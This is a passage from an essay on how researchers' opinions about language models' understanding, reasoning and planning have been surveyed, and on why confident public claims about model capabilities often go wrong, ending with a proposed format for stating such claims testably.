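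Respondents were asked whether they agreed that "some generative model trained only on text", given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. The share was 67% for models that also learn from images and other kinds of data. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should.

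The statement is close to what Bender and Koller had denied two years earlier with their octopus argument. Specialists had no consensus on the question in 2022, so the claim that they used to dismiss the idea that language models could understand language is true of only about half of them.

The 51% figure depends partly on who answered. In the United States 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. If they had made up 35% of the sample, and agreement within each region had stayed the same, overall agreement would have been roughly 45%.

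### Misjudging colleagues

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how many of their peers would agree with each statement. The predictions were furthest off for the statement that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, using resources that could exist this century, would be enough to solve any important practical problem in NLP. Respondents expected 47% agreement on average, but only 17% agreed.

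They also expected 65% to say that the field focuses too much on benchmark scores, but 88% did. They expected 53% to want more insights from other disciplines, but 82% did. People who were completely confident in their predictions were off by 20.9 percentage points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident.

On whether text-only models could understand language, the average prediction was 49%, almost exactly right. Michael and colleagues conclude that the field knew this was controversial. That may be true, but the average is weak evidence for it. Respondents chose among five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%, each counted as its midpoint, so random guesses would have averaged 50%.

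The error about scaling is a reason to distrust memories of what "everyone" believed. In 2022 a researcher could easily have concluded from conferences and Twitter that about half the field expected scale to solve everything, and later have said that a consensus had collapsed when there had never been one.

### Intelligence, reasoning and scale

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and other fields, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. About 71% disagreed with the statement "Current LLM-based systems are intelligent", and about 60% doubted that future systems based on similar technology would be. More respondents called ants intelligent than called chatbots such as ChatGPT intelligent.

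Senior researchers were the most sceptical, with about 77% disagreeing, while about 48% of postdocs and 56% of students agreed. About 86% of computational linguists disagreed, while about 45% of cognitive scientists agreed. People who wanted to build intelligent technology were also more likely to think it already existed, perhaps because optimists choose this goal or because having it makes people more optimistic.

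Højer and colleagues also asked respondents which abilities on a list current systems lacked, and 59% ticked reasoning and 58% ticked planning. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring belief in the claims that models cannot reason or plan. Only a few months before the survey, OpenAI had released o1-preview, which solved nearly all of PlanBench's ordinary block problems.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a third survey in March 2025. AAAI (2025) reports that 475 people took part, of whom 67% were mainly from academia and 53% were from North America. The most widely quoted result is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought that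 scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The question was about current AI approaches in general, but the headline is only about language models. The 76% may also be a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. For example, only 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI. Someone can also doubt that scaling will lead to AGI while accepting that models plan, reason and prove theorems.

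AAAI's questions about reasoning have had less attention but are more relevant to the disputes over language models. When asked what a process needs to count as reasoning, 57% of respondents chose multiple steps towards a conclusion and 37% chose guaranteed correctness. So for most of these respondents, the possibility of mistakes would not by itself disqualify a model's work as reasoning. But 62% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning that they apply explicit rules to symbols, as classical planners do.

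In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts a similar question about AGI, which he defined as AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. The respondents were about 10% of those he had emailed. Only 27% agreed that "Existing ML [machine learning] paradigms can produce AGI". On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), academics averaged 2.40 and people working on AI safety averaged 3.57.

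### Why these surveys don't form a trend

A reader could use the first two surveys to argue that opinion moved in either direction. In 2022, 51% thought a text-only model could understand language, and by early 2025 only 29% thought current systems were intelligent, so researchers seem to have become more sceptical. But Højer and colleagues also found that only 36% ticked language understanding as something current systems lack. They compare this with the even split in 2022 and conclude that opinion has become more favourable.

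Neither comparison shows whether opinions moved, because the questions differed. Michael and colleagues asked whether some model, even one not yet built, could ever understand language. Højer and colleagues asked about existing systems, and someone can think that a future model could understand language but that ChatGPT doesn't. Calling a model intelligent is also different from saying that it understands language, and only 57% of respondents in the later survey considered language understanding relevant to intelligence.

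The two surveys also collected answers differently. In 2022 respondents had to lean one way or say that they couldn't judge. In the later survey they ticked the items they considered lacking, and a blank box could mean that the respondent thought the ability was present, was unsure or had skipped the item. For example, 47% did not tick embodiment, which the survey defined as being situated in a physical environment, although ChatGPT has no body. The 36% therefore doesn't imply that the other 64% believe models understand language.

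The samples came from different populations. Michael and colleagues restricted theirs to published NLP researchers, while Højer and colleagues also recruited neuroscientists, psychologists and others through mailing lists and social media. A different mix of respondents can change the average even if nobody changes their mind. If half of Field's respondents had been safety researchers and half academics, their average answer about AGI would have been about 3.0, which is neutral, instead of the 2.54 he reported.

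Chance adds a further problem. Suppose two surveys used the same question and drew perfectly random samples of n₁ and n₂ people from the same large population. If the true share agreeing was p both times, the difference between the two results would usually, about 95% of the time, be no larger than

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂).

For samples of 327 and 303 people, with half of each agreeing, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the two results is about 8 percentage points. Real surveys have larger errors because volunteers aren't a random sample, and adding more volunteers doesn't remove that bias.

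### Asking the same people again

Asking researchers the same question repeatedly gives better evidence of how their opinions have moved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasting, reports a sharp change in researchers' median estimate of when AI will outperform people, from 2061 in results published in 2018 to 2047 in a 2023 survey. The review also warns that such surveys are sensitive to how questions are framed and who chooses to answer.

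Researchers can separate real changes of mind from changes in the sample by surveying the same people again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from a panel that includes experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions). In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panel members estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

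Among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average estimate rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 15% of participants raised their estimate by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. Comparing two separate samples would not have shown most of these individual changes and could easily have missed the small average shift.

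The subject was AI's impact, though, so the result doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about what happens inside a language model. The panel isn't a sample of language researchers either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) describes an earlier round in which only 63 of the 277 experts who answered were computer scientists. The others were economists, people working in industry and policy think tank staff.

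That earlier round covered reasoning indirectly. In August and September 2025 the Institute asked what share of its expert panel would, by the end of 2030, call various weaknesses "a serious cognitive limitation" of the best AI systems. The median prediction was 30% for shallow reasoning and 50% for a limited ability to generalise. These are predictions about colleagues' future opinions, so they don't show how many of the experts thought in 2025 that AI reasoning was shallow.

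An expert's forecast of what will happen is easy to confuse with their forecast of what colleagues will say. An expert might be certain that shallow reasoning will remain a serious problem but expect only 30% of colleagues to admit it. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel, after readers objected to its description of a question with the same structure, according to comments on the post. NLP researchers' guesses about scaling also showed that people can be very wrong about what their colleagues believe today, let alone in five years.

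A survey could measure a flip in opinion by putting the same precisely worded statement to the same population every year. Michael and colleagues' rule for whom to include, two papers in three years, would be easy to reuse. The statement should name a task and a type of model, such as whether a reasoning model without tools can solve new planning problems, and the survey should ask about existing systems separately from all possible ones. Respondents could also say what they mean by "plan" or "understand", so that a change in definition wouldn't be mistaken for a change of mind.

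Such a survey would need both returning participants and new ones. Højer and colleagues found much less scepticism among students than among senior researchers. If the students keep their views as they replace retiring researchers, the field's majority view could change without anyone changing their mind. Resurveying only the same people would not detect this shift, and surveying only new people each time would not show whether a shift came from turnover or from people changing their minds.

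### Individual conversions and remembered consensus

Without such surveys, people often judge opinion in the field by which researchers have publicly changed their minds. Kambhampati's group accepted that o1 does something like reasoning, and Melanie Mitchell came to accept that Othello-GPT represents the board internally. Both are real changes of view, and each followed an experiment, so they are more informative than a change of tone. But researchers who keep their old view have little reason to announce it, so counting public changes of mind will exaggerate how far the field has moved. Bender still defends the phrase "stochastic parrot", so her later statement that it was never an empirical claim doesn't count as a change of mind.

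Changes in wording also give some evidence of changes in opinion. John Pavlus writes in Quanta Magazine that scare quotes around AI "reasoning" were more common in 2024 and may now seem "downright churlish". This is one writer's impression. People may also drop the quotation marks because "reasoning" has become a standard name for a type of model, even if they have not decided that the model reasons.

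Papers that describe an earlier consensus need the same caution, because a result looks more important if everyone previously believed the opposite. Corrêa and colleagues present their planning results as overturning earlier studies, and readers can check this by comparing the experiments. Statements about past opinion are harder to check. AAAI's report says that "even five years ago, most AI researchers would have laughed" at guiding leading AI systems with instructions in plain English. It may be right, but it cites no survey of what researchers thought then.

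### Which shifts are documented?

The best-documented shifts are in expectations about the future. Between the surveys, researchers brought forward their estimates of when AI will outperform people, and the Institute's panel came to expect a slightly larger impact. Højer and colleagues describe a later change in opinion on language understanding, but only the even split in 2022 is well documented.

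At the end of 2024, majorities of those surveyed said that current systems could neither plan nor reason. None of the later surveys repeated the question after models had matched competition-winning planners and helped to prove famous theorems. Opinion may well have moved a long way since then, but the size of the change is unknown. None of the surveys covered whether models prepare later words in advance, form internal models of the world or gain abilities suddenly. Statements that most researchers now accept or reject those claims therefore rest on published arguments and individual testimony.

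In the Institute's 2025 round, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2027. One expert doubted that current AI could do "creative mathematical work at all". In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, written in Lean. That November, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. A single event that forecasters considered unlikely doesn't prove that 10% was a bad estimate, or show how many experts have since changed their minds.

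## Why do confident statements go wrong, and how could they be made better?

An expert who gives an event a 10% chance has admitted that it might happen. Most public claims about language models come with no probability, no date and no named model, so readers naturally take them to cover every model, including later ones. Six mistakes recur in the claims that fell:

- Inferring a limit from the training objective. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that "Three plus five equals" was beyond any pure language model, and GPT-3 was adding two-digit numbers the same year.
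- Turning "this model failed" into "such models cannot". GPT-4's failures on block puzzles became "LLMs can't plan".
- Letting one artefact explain every case. Exact-match scoring produces some sudden jumps in ability, and Stanford's announcement dismissed them all.
- Leaving the key word undefined. Othello-GPT has a "world model" on one definition and lacks one on another.
- Reading a high score as a general ability. Many people took GPT-4's bar exam result as a sign that it could do a lawyer's work.
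- Repeating a result after better models have replaced the ones it tested. ACPBench Hard reached a verdict on leading models in 2026, but the best model it had tested dated from 2024.

Sceptics and enthusiasts both make these mistakes. Palminteri and Pistilli suggest in *The Cognitive Biases Behind Inflationary and Deflationary Claims about Large Language Models* that wishful thinking, cognitive dissonance and an illusion of deep understanding may push people to either extreme. That may be true, but explaining why someone holds a view doesn't show that the view is wrong, and mistakes of inference are easier to check than biases.

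### What a model's training can explain

Many dismissals of language models depend on the word "just". In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff call this "Justaism". They object that people who describe a model as just a next-token predictor often don't say which critical ability it lacks or give evidence that the ability is missing.

Suppose a model answers a logic question correctly, and a sceptic explains the answer by the model's training. *Deflating Deflationism* argues that, to undermine the claim that the model reasoned, the sceptic must show that the two explanations compete and that the one about training is better.

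Two explanations of the same behavior can often both be true. A neuroscientist can explain why someone reached for a glass by describing nerve signals, and the person also reached for it because they were thirsty. Similarly, predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small exercise in logic.

Explaining a model's behavior by saying "it predicts the next token" is also uninformative, because that is true of a model that passes every altered false-belief story and of one that fails them all. Ullman had a more specific hypothesis, that GPT-3.5 was matching superficial patterns, so he expected small changes to the stories to make it fail. His experiment could have shown that this hypothesis was wrong.

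"Deflating Deflationism" accepts that training sometimes does explain the behaviour away. A model that has learned from many human descriptions of pain and joy could produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything, so its reports are poor evidence of feelings. The paper therefore defends only crediting models with beliefs and desires in a thin sense, as internal states that represent something and influence behaviour in the right way. It is much more cautious about consciousness. Two of its four authors worked at Google when they wrote it, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting them.

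### Failures that prove less than they seem to

Hype about AI was already a common complaint in 2021, when Samuel Bowman of New York University warned about the opposite problem in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. He called it "underclaiming" when research papers imply that the best systems are significantly less capable than they are.

One of his examples concerns SQuAD, a test in which a model answers questions about a passage. In 2017 Jia and Liang made changes to the passages that fooled many of the best models but not people. The strongest model's score fell from 81 to 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on the same altered passages, with half the error rate of the earlier model. Researchers still kept citing the 2017 result as if it described neural networks in general. An award-winning 2020 paper cited it to support a statement about "current deep learning systems".

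Researchers usually analyse models that are no longer new. Bowman randomly chose ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. None tested a model released after summer 2019, and five tested only BERT, from 2018. The median delay between a model's release and the analysis was almost three years. Careful analysis takes time, so some delay is unavoidable, but results can be very different for a newer model. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model with a nearly identical design, scored 96%. Someone who reads the recent literature on a problem is therefore likely to compare the successes of new models with the weaknesses of old ones.

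Papers also cite arguments in support of conclusions that don't follow from them. Bowman accepts Bender and Koller's argument that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, provided that "meaning" is a relation to something outside language. He points out that, on that definition, a translation system could use a detailed internal model of the world and still have no access to meaning. The argument is therefore no basis for predicting how well the system translates. But one paper cited it as evidence about how models succeed on tests of language understanding, and another used it to justify a new training technique that still gave the model only text.

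To build an adversarial test set, people write questions while interacting with a model and keep the ones it gets wrong. That model will therefore score zero on the finished test, and similar models will probably do badly too. Bowman notes that the same procedure could produce a test on which a careful person scores zero, because people often disagree about what a sentence implies. These tests help researchers find weaknesses, but the scores don't measure how common those weaknesses are. According to Bowman, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" overlooked this problem when it cited results on test data that an algorithm had selected with the help of weak models.

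Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly less capable than the best available, and whether the testers set out to trick that model or one like it. He deliberately limits this rule to reports of failure, which go out of date sooner than reports of success because developers try to reproduce a model's successes in the next generation and remove its failures.

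Even a test of the newest model can miss an ability. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always means the ability is missing, and they describe several other causes, such as a test that requires an extra skill. Hu and Frank (2024) tested grammar by asking models which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also checked which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, since a model can follow a grammatical rule without being able to answer questions about it. Spelling questions have a similar problem, because a model may receive "strawberry" as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", which makes it hard to count the r's.

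A model may also need more computation. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built one that can repeat part of its internal processing before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because "the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions, the model ranked "jars" above the correct answer, "glow sticks". With more repetitions and no other change to the model, it ranked "glow sticks" higher. In other networks, memorised answers can interfere with a general method the network has already learned, as happened with modular arithmetic.

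Millière and Rathkopf also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it succeeds using a different method from people. They argue that a model with a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person uses that procedure. A table of memorised sums wouldn't count, because it would be useless for new numbers. One objection is that human thought should be the standard, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking in language. Millière and Rathkopf agree that researchers have to start from human abilities, but they say the definition of an ability can't include the physical material that implements it. If reasoning required a brain by definition, no experiment on a computer could count as evidence of it.

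People also make some mistakes that look completely thoughtless. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the story is about Noah. "Deflating Deflationism" compares this with models' mistakes on a riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models kept giving it even when the story said that she had died in the crash. One user concluded that AI was "still at the point of pure regurgitation", but nobody concludes from the Moses mistake that people can't reason.

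The comparison is only suggestive, because few people would make the mistake about the surgeon. The paper also concedes that a catastrophic enough pattern of errors would be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, but it rules out going straight from one strange answer to a general verdict.

### High scores that prove less than they seem to

OpenAI emphasised GPT-4's results on professional exams when it released the model in March 2023. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* with evidence that the model had memorised some test questions. Horace He had found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy programming problems from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor found more precisely that it regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none published after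 12 September. GPT-4's training data ended that month.

GPT-4 did very badly on OpenAI's own programming tests. These used recent problems, so having older problems in the training data didn't affect the results. The worry was about the other exams. Most were publicly available, and nobody could easily sort their questions by date. OpenAI had searched the training data for matching strings of 50 characters, but that check would miss a question with different names and numbers.

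Narayanan and Kapoor considered contamination the smaller problem. A bar exam is useful for people because someone who passes it usually has other skills that the exam doesn't measure directly, but nobody had shown that this was true of language models. Researchers call this a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users want to know whether a model can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children, and don't really care about its score on a particular mathematics test.

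Martínez similarly says in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* that the essays, on which GPT-4 struggled, are closer to a lawyer's daily work than the rest of the exam.

The post by Narayanan and Kapoor also shows how easily a careful critic can rely on an older model. They wrote that "GPT" is highly sensitive to the wording of a question, which they took as a further sign of memorisation. Their example was a business-school question that Melanie Mitchell had altered to make ChatGPT answer wrongly. That version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. A reader tried the same question on GPT-4 and reported that it gave the right answer every time. The test was brief, but the reader could run it because the post had named the model that failed.

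### Why early results swing so far

A striking first result and a second that contradicts it can both be exaggerated. John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos found this pattern in medical research and called it the Proteus phenomenon, after the shape-changing Greek god. Their study, *Early extreme contradictory estimates may appear in published research* (2005), tracked how evidence accumulated on 44 questions about genetic links to disease and 37 about health treatments.

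For the genetic questions, the researchers looked at when the most extreme results appeared. By the first point where studies could be compared, the result most favourable to a link had appeared in 22 cases and the least favourable in 10. At the next comparison, the least favourable result appeared in 15 cases and the most favourable in 5. Later studies disagreed less. The researchers didn't find this sequence in randomised trials of treatments, which take longer and test a question chosen in advance.

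Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, attributes the pattern to what journals prefer to publish. They give priority to impressive findings, and may do the same for results that strongly contradict them, while modest or inconclusive studies have to wait. His example is a gene that appeared on the cover of *Nature* in 1994. A study of a few hundred people reported that its variants explained 75% of the genetic variation in bone density, but a later study about a hundred times as large found that they explained less than 1%.

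Early clinical trials can also report exaggerated effects. AJMC's *Early results from clinical trials of chronic conditions are often exaggerated* describes Mayo Clinic research that found this problem in 37% of the studies reviewed. In those cases, the first or second trial reported an effect 2.67 times larger than later trials did.

Publishing extreme results first may be useful to researchers. *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective* defends the practice with a simulation in which scientists keep testing and correcting the current consensus. This defence depends on people following the whole sequence of studies. Someone who hears only about the first study, or only about the rebuttal, will be left with one of the extreme results.

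Several disputes about language models look similar. Kosinski's claim about theory of mind led to Ullman's rebuttal and then to more mixed findings, and the claim that abilities emerge suddenly followed the same course. But these are selected examples, and Ioannidis wrote that the extent of the phenomenon in other fields needed more study. Language models also differ from genes, because a new model may have an ability that the last one lacked, while a gene's effect on bone density doesn't change between two studies.

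### How much should one test change your mind?

Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how far a test result should change someone's confidence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a model has some ability. If it does, it will pass a certain test with probability 0.6, since a bad prompt or a shortage of computing time may make it fail. If it doesn't, it will pass by luck or a shortcut with probability 0.05. After a pass, the probability that it has the ability is

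(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.325 ≈ 0.92.

After a failure it is

(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.20 / 0.675 ≈ 0.30.

The failure is evidence that the model lacks the ability, but concluding from it that the model can't do the task would be wrong about 30% of the time in these circumstances.

Now suppose that the test questions have leaked into the training data. A model without the ability can pass by memory, and its chance of passing rises from 0.05 to 0.30. A pass then gives

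(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67.

The model's score hasn't changed, but it is now much weaker evidence. By contrast, if better prompting and more computing time raise an able model's chance of passing to 0.95 without helping models that lack the ability, a failure becomes almost conclusive evidence that a model lacks it.

| Test | Chance that an able model passes | Chance that another model passes | Probability of ability after a pass | Probability of ability after a failure |
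|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Leaked questions | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Better elicitation | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A second failure on the original test would lower the probability from 0.30 to 0.15, but only if the two failures were independent. If the same bad prompt caused both, the second would add almost no evidence. So a hundred failures on similar questions can be weaker evidence than a few under different conditions.

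The starting probability also matters. After a pass on the original test, a sceptic who began at 0.1 should move to 0.57, and an enthusiast who began at 0.9 should move to 0.99, so they can agree about the test and still disagree about the model. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applies the same reasoning to research in general, arguing that a finding is less likely to be true if the hypothesis was unlikely to begin with. His 2006 essay gives the example of a small medical trial. If the odds that the treatment works are 1 to 10 beforehand, and the trial would detect a real effect only 20% of the time, a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level has only a 28% chance of being true.

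These numbers apply only to the model that took the test. They don't give the probability that a later model with more training will have the ability, so even the 0.05 in the last row wouldn't justify claiming that "such models cannot" do it.

### The case for blunt correction

The best reason to correct exaggeration forcefully is that it does harm. Kearns notes that medical AI can injure patients if hospitals adopt it too soon because they overestimate what it can do. Bowman also thinks that hype encourages reckless use. As an example of hype, he cites a prominent 2018 paper that he says severely overstated its results by claiming that machine translation had reached human parity.

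In *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan analysed more than 50 articles from five major outlets and documented how such claims reach the public. One, a 1,500-word *New York Times* feature about the education product Bakpax, relied almost entirely on company spokespeople and played down the work teachers did to keep the system running. Bakpax closed in 2022. Another, from CNN, had the headline "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease". The study behind it had found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices, and an expert quoted at the end of the article said this was the real message.

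A correction with many qualifications may also never reach the people who need it, especially when the claim it corrects is simple and exciting. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that news articles seldom have enough space to explain how researchers calculated an accuracy figure. Bloom was brief, blunt and correct when he called the announcement about ten Erdős problems "a dramatic misrepresentation".

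People can also have good reason to act as if a model lacks an ability when they aren't sure that it does. If wrongly relying on a model would do nine times as much harm as wrongly doing without it, relying on it is worthwhile only if the probability that it has the ability is above 0.9. In the example above, a pass on the original test would be just enough, and a pass on the leaked test would fall far short. "Don't use this chatbot to check drug doses" can therefore be good advice even if the chatbot would probably get the doses right.

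But that advice is about a particular product and use. Researchers can give it without saying that language models can't understand medicine, and the broader statement may make the warning less effective. Bowman describes a company that can see its system working well. If researchers tell the company that the system doesn't understand language, it has little reason to believe them when they add that the system is biased against some users. He offers no data on how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible. He also argues that understating what current systems can do leaves society less prepared for more capable ones.

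The checklist of pitfalls shows how a campaign against hype can become one-sided. It lists unjustified claims of future progress as a pitfall for journalists, but not unjustified claims that progress will stop. It also criticizes the phrase "the elemental act of next-word prediction" for hiding how mundane the task is, although predicting the next word can be as hard as factoring a large number.

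### A form for public claims

A claim about what a language model can or cannot do should give readers enough information to test it and to notice when it has expired. That takes six pieces of information:

1. The model and the date. "ChatGPT" isn't enough, because the same name has covered very different models.
2. The task and the elicitation, including the prompt, tools, computing time and number of attempts.
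3. The metric, and how consistently the model succeeds.
4. The definition of any disputed word.
5. How far the claim generalises, for example to other tasks, other models or models not yet built.
6. A result that would change the author's mind.

Claims that a model succeeded need as much detail about how the result was obtained as claims that it failed. In May 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues examined a Google announcement that AI agents had written an operating system for $916. Google had published the cost but not the long prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the code was new or how well it worked.

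Two models with the same accuracy may also differ in how predictably they fail. A model that always solves the same nine tasks out of ten has the same average as one that solves each of the ten tasks nine times out of ten. Someone can use the first model safely by avoiding one task, but the second could fail at any time. Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan have co-written a paper that proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy.

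Even the term "language model" needs a definition. Rogers and Luccioni (2023) complained that researchers had no working definition of a large language model, and proposed one in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*. Without an agreed definition, people can't tell whether a reasoning model is a counterexample to a claim about language models or falls outside it.

"LLMs can't plan" could have taken this form in early 2024:

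> GPT-4, tested in 2023 without tools, solved about a third of 600 puzzles that involved stacking three to five blocks, where "solved" means that a validator accepted the plan. When we disguised the names of the actions, it solved at most 9% with any prompt we tried. We think current language models mostly retrieve familiar plans, but we have not tested models trained to work through problems step by step. We would change our minds about language models in general if one solved more than half of the disguised puzzles without help.

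OpenAI's o1-preview solved 52.8% of the disguised puzzles that September. Readers of the longer version would have known at once that this result mattered, and would have had less to argue about afterwards. The headline could still have been short, such as "GPT-4 fails simple planning puzzles when the words change".

"Emergent abilities are a mirage" needs a similar change. In 2023 it could have read:

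> When we tested GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition, scores jumped as the models got larger if we counted only fully correct answers, but scores for the same answers rose smoothly if we gave credit for each correct digit or token. We call a jump a "mirage" if it disappears when the scoring changes. The choice of scoring explains some of the jumps that others have reported, and we suspect it explains many more, but we have not shown that it explains all of them. We also have not shown that anyone can predict what a larger model will be able to do. A jump that remained under several continuous measures would be evidence against scoring as a general explanation.

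Du and colleagues reported such a case the next year. A press office with room for one sentence could have written, "Some sudden gains in AI ability come from how researchers score the tests."
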